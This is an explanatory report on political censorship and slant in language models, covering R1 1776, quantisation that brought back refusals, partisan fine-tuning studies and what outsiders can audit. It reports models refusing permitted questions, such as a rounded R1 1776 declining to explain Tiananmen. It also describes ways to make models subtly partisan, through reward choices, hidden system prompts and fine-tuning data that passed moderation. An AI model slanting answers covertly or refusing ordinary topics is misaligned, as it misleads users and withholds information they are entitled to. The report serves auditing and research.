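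*Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 1776 with Microsoft's own retrained version of R1, using about 3,300 prompts on blocked topics in 11 languages. R1 1776 answered 99.1% of them and Microsoft's version 99.3%, while the original R1 answered fewer than half. When asked for the pros and cons of population control, the original praised the Chinese government's policies and listed no cons. R1 1776 listed both, including forced sterilisation and the harm done by China's one-child policy.

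Microsoft's grader rated R1 1776 as less satisfying than Microsoft's own model, perhaps because its answers often followed a template. Microsoft was judging a rival with its own grader, so this comparison deserves some caution, but it had no reason to exaggerate how many questions the rival answered.

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found a problem that a fixed list of questions had missed. They tested two versions of a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion parameters. The full-precision version stores each weight in 16 bits, while the other rounds each weight to 8 bits, a common way to halve the memory a model needs. The full-precision version answered questions about all the Chinese political topics they tried, but the rounded one refused questions on ten groups of topics. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it replied that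 it could not answer.

One possible explanation is that retraining changed many weights only slightly, so rounding erased the changes. For example, if retraining moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, rounding it to the nearest tenth returns it to 0.5. A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company's own service had been running the rounded version, so the effect reached paying customers. Perplexity fixed this by April 8, 2025.

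R1 1776 may also have refused more often in Chinese. News Minimalist's *AI responses on China vary by language used*, a brief summary of another outlet's report, says a developer found that the model refused many requests written in Chinese. This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's result across 11 languages. If the developer used Perplexity's service before the fix, the rounding could explain the discrepancy.

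Other groups have removed R1's refusals without retraining it on new answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes a method that finds the parameters most closely associated with censorship and deletes them, while largely preserving the model's scores on standard tests. It concludes that R1's censorship was neither a thin layer over a neutral model nor a permanent part of it.

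Anyone who removes a model's restrictions also decides what replaces them. Microsoft added 110,000 training examples about safety and when to decline a request. Its version of R1 refused, on copyright grounds, to write out the lyrics of Billy Joel's "Piano Man", which both the original R1 and Perplexity's R1 1776 attempted to do. Microsoft and Perplexity started from the same Chinese weights, but their models follow different rules.

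### Models that speak for one side

People were retraining models for political purposes well before R1. In his 2024 study, Rozado made three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each from a different collection of text:

- LeftWingGPT learned from 34,434 passages, including articles from The Atlantic and The New Yorker and extracts from books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz.
- RightWingGPT learned from 31,848 passages, including articles from National Review and The American Conservative and extracts from writers such as Thomas Sowell.
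- DepolarizingGPT learned from 14,293 passages, mostly longer ones, drawn from a think tank and a book that try to integrate left-wing and right-wing ideas.

He added machine-written answers of the matching kind to each collection. On the political questionnaires, the first two models moved in the intended directions and the third came closer to the centre.

A model that can accurately present the views of several parties could be more useful to voters than one that presents only one side. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) tried to build such a model from Meta's Llama 3 8B. They trained it on about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had written for Smartvote, the voting quiz that Barmettler later gave to 72 models. Each training example paired two real comments on the same question in the same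 language. When the prompt told the model to answer as a member of the centre-right FDP, for example, they trained it to prefer an FDP candidate's comment over one from another party's candidate.

ChatGPT's attempts at the same task showed why retraining was needed. Asked whether the state should do more for equal opportunity in education, ChatGPT wrote nearly the same supportive answer for all four governing parties. In the retrained Llama's answers, the FDP replied that schools were a matter for the cantons, and the right-wing SVP replied that promoting low achievers was no solution.

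Stammbach and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of words that two parties' answers shared by the total number of distinct words in the two answers, so a lower score means more variety. The average was 0.24 for the retrained Llama, about half of ChatGPT's. To check accuracy, the researchers also scored how similar the answers were to the candidates' real comments, with higher scores meaning more similar. ChatGPT scored 0.24 with instructions alone and 0.49 when the prompt included some real comments as examples, while the retrained Llama scored 0.64. Human judges preferred the retrained Llama's answers in about 60% of comparisons, usually because they were more accurate, though they were often slightly less nuanced.

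The researchers then proposed that the model write one answer for each party and a stronger model summarise the answers. This gives the reader a balanced overview without requiring any single answer to be neutral.

### Making a model more partisan

Retraining can increase a slant as easily as reduce it. Phan and colleagues' method gives the highest reward to answers rated 3 on the scale. Rewarding 1 or 5 most instead would train the model to slant subtly left or right, and Gemini's reference answers would already provide examples.

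Text for retraining a model to lean left or right is easy to find. A project described in Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) used posts from Truth Social to push models to the right and political discussions from Reddit to push them to the left. Someone with the weights may not need to retrain the model. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports that changing the output of selected internal components while a model is running shifted its political answers in several languages.

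People who alter a model don't have to tell anyone. They can give it a neutral name and offer it through an ordinary chat window. Its users may not notice a bias, as many participants in Fisher and colleagues' experiment did not. The original developer can't withdraw the weights once people have copied them. Licences such as Llama's prohibit some uses, but enforcing them requires finding out who is running the model.

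### What users of closed models can change

Closed models can be steered too, but only as far as their developers allow. An ordinary user can ask for neutrality, which made answers seem less slanted to Americans in the experiment by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall. A company that builds on the developer interface has more control because it can write its own system prompt. The model's developer may still add instructions that nobody else can remove, as Convovo suspected when it found unexplained text in every request to Grok.

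System prompts can easily produce a slant. Phan and colleagues gave four closed models hidden instructions to write subtly left-wing or right-wing answers. Claude, Gemini and Grok produced pairs of answers that differed strongly on at least 94% of topics, while GPT-5.5 did so on only 11.7%. Removing a slant with a prompt is harder. Anthropic's instructions on even-handedness made Claude's wording more equal but its answers less helpful, whereas retraining improved Qwen on both measures. These are different models, so the results don't prove that training always works better than a prompt.

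Some developers also sell fine-tuning, in which a customer uploads example answers and the developer trains a private copy of a closed model on them. Rozado made all three of his models this way, without access to GPT-3.5's weights. Graham and colleagues used a similar service to shift GPT-4.1's politics, and their slanted economics answers passed moderation. Training on answers about workplace policy or practical finance also shifted the model's politics, while its score on a mathematics test stayed within one percentage point. A developer that checks customers' data only for harmful content could therefore miss a political effect.

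OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning of its closed models. *Supervised fine-tuning*, a page in the company's documentation, lists only models from the GPT-4.1 family, which dates from April 2025. OpenAI notified customers of changes to the service on May 7, 2026. According to an email quoted in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on the company's developer forum, existing customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027. Models they have already tuned will work until OpenAI retires the base models. People who downloaded gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, have no such deadline for fine-tuning it.

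### What outsiders can check at each level of openness

Openness also determines how much an outsider can learn about a slant. The table compares three levels.

| What is public | What outsiders can check | What they still can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only (GPT, Claude, Gemini) | Whether the product leaned on the day of the test | Whether the weights, the system prompt or a filter caused it |
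| Weights (DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama) | Whether the model itself leans, now or years later, and what retraining changes | Which training text or ratings caused the lean |
| Weights, data and code (OLMo, Apertus) | How much left-wing and right-wing text the model learned from, and what happens after a change to it | What the developer intended |

When researchers can see only a model's answers, even which tests they can run depends on the company. Rager and colleagues needed a feature that Anthropic's developer interface offered but the interfaces for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not, so Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only closed model they could examine.

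A fixed copy of the weights removes this dependence. It also lets researchers separate trained refusals from external filtering. *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that outsiders can't do this with a closed model. But the copy researchers test must be the one people use. Perplexity published one version of R1 1776 and served its customers another, and even a perfect audit of the published weights would not have revealed the difference.

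Researchers also can't tell from the weights why a model refuses a topic. Rager and colleagues point out that the developer may have trained the refusal deliberately, or the model may have generalised it from examples about something else, and only the training data can show which. Public data also let researchers check their own methods. Rager and colleagues first tried their method on Tulu 3, whose safety training data are public, and it found 30 of the 36 topics on the known list. Nobody can calculate the same figure for R1, because DeepSeek has not published a list.

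Even with the training data available, the cause of a model's positions isn't obvious. The match between OLMo 3's positions and its training text, for instance, is only a correlation. Testing whether the text caused the positions would mean changing it and pretraining the model again, which would cost far more than retraining Qwen with 1,000 prompts.

### Who uses these freedoms

Few people download a model, let alone alter one. Perplexity's page for R1 1776 has recorded 57,030 downloads in a single month, some of them probably repeat downloads by the same organisations. By comparison, Stammbach and colleagues in 2024 put the combined users of ChatGPT, Gemini and similar products at hundreds of millions.

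The hardware is one obstacle. R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters, and at two bytes each, the weights alone take up about 1.3 terabytes of memory. Qwen3-14B needs about 28 gigabytes, which fits on a powerful home computer, but a model that small is less capable. So most users of open-weight models reach them through a company's website or app, where the company chooses the version, the rounding and the system prompt. These users depend on the host's choices much as users of a closed model depend on the developer's, though they can switch hosts more easily than a ChatGPT user can find another source of GPT.
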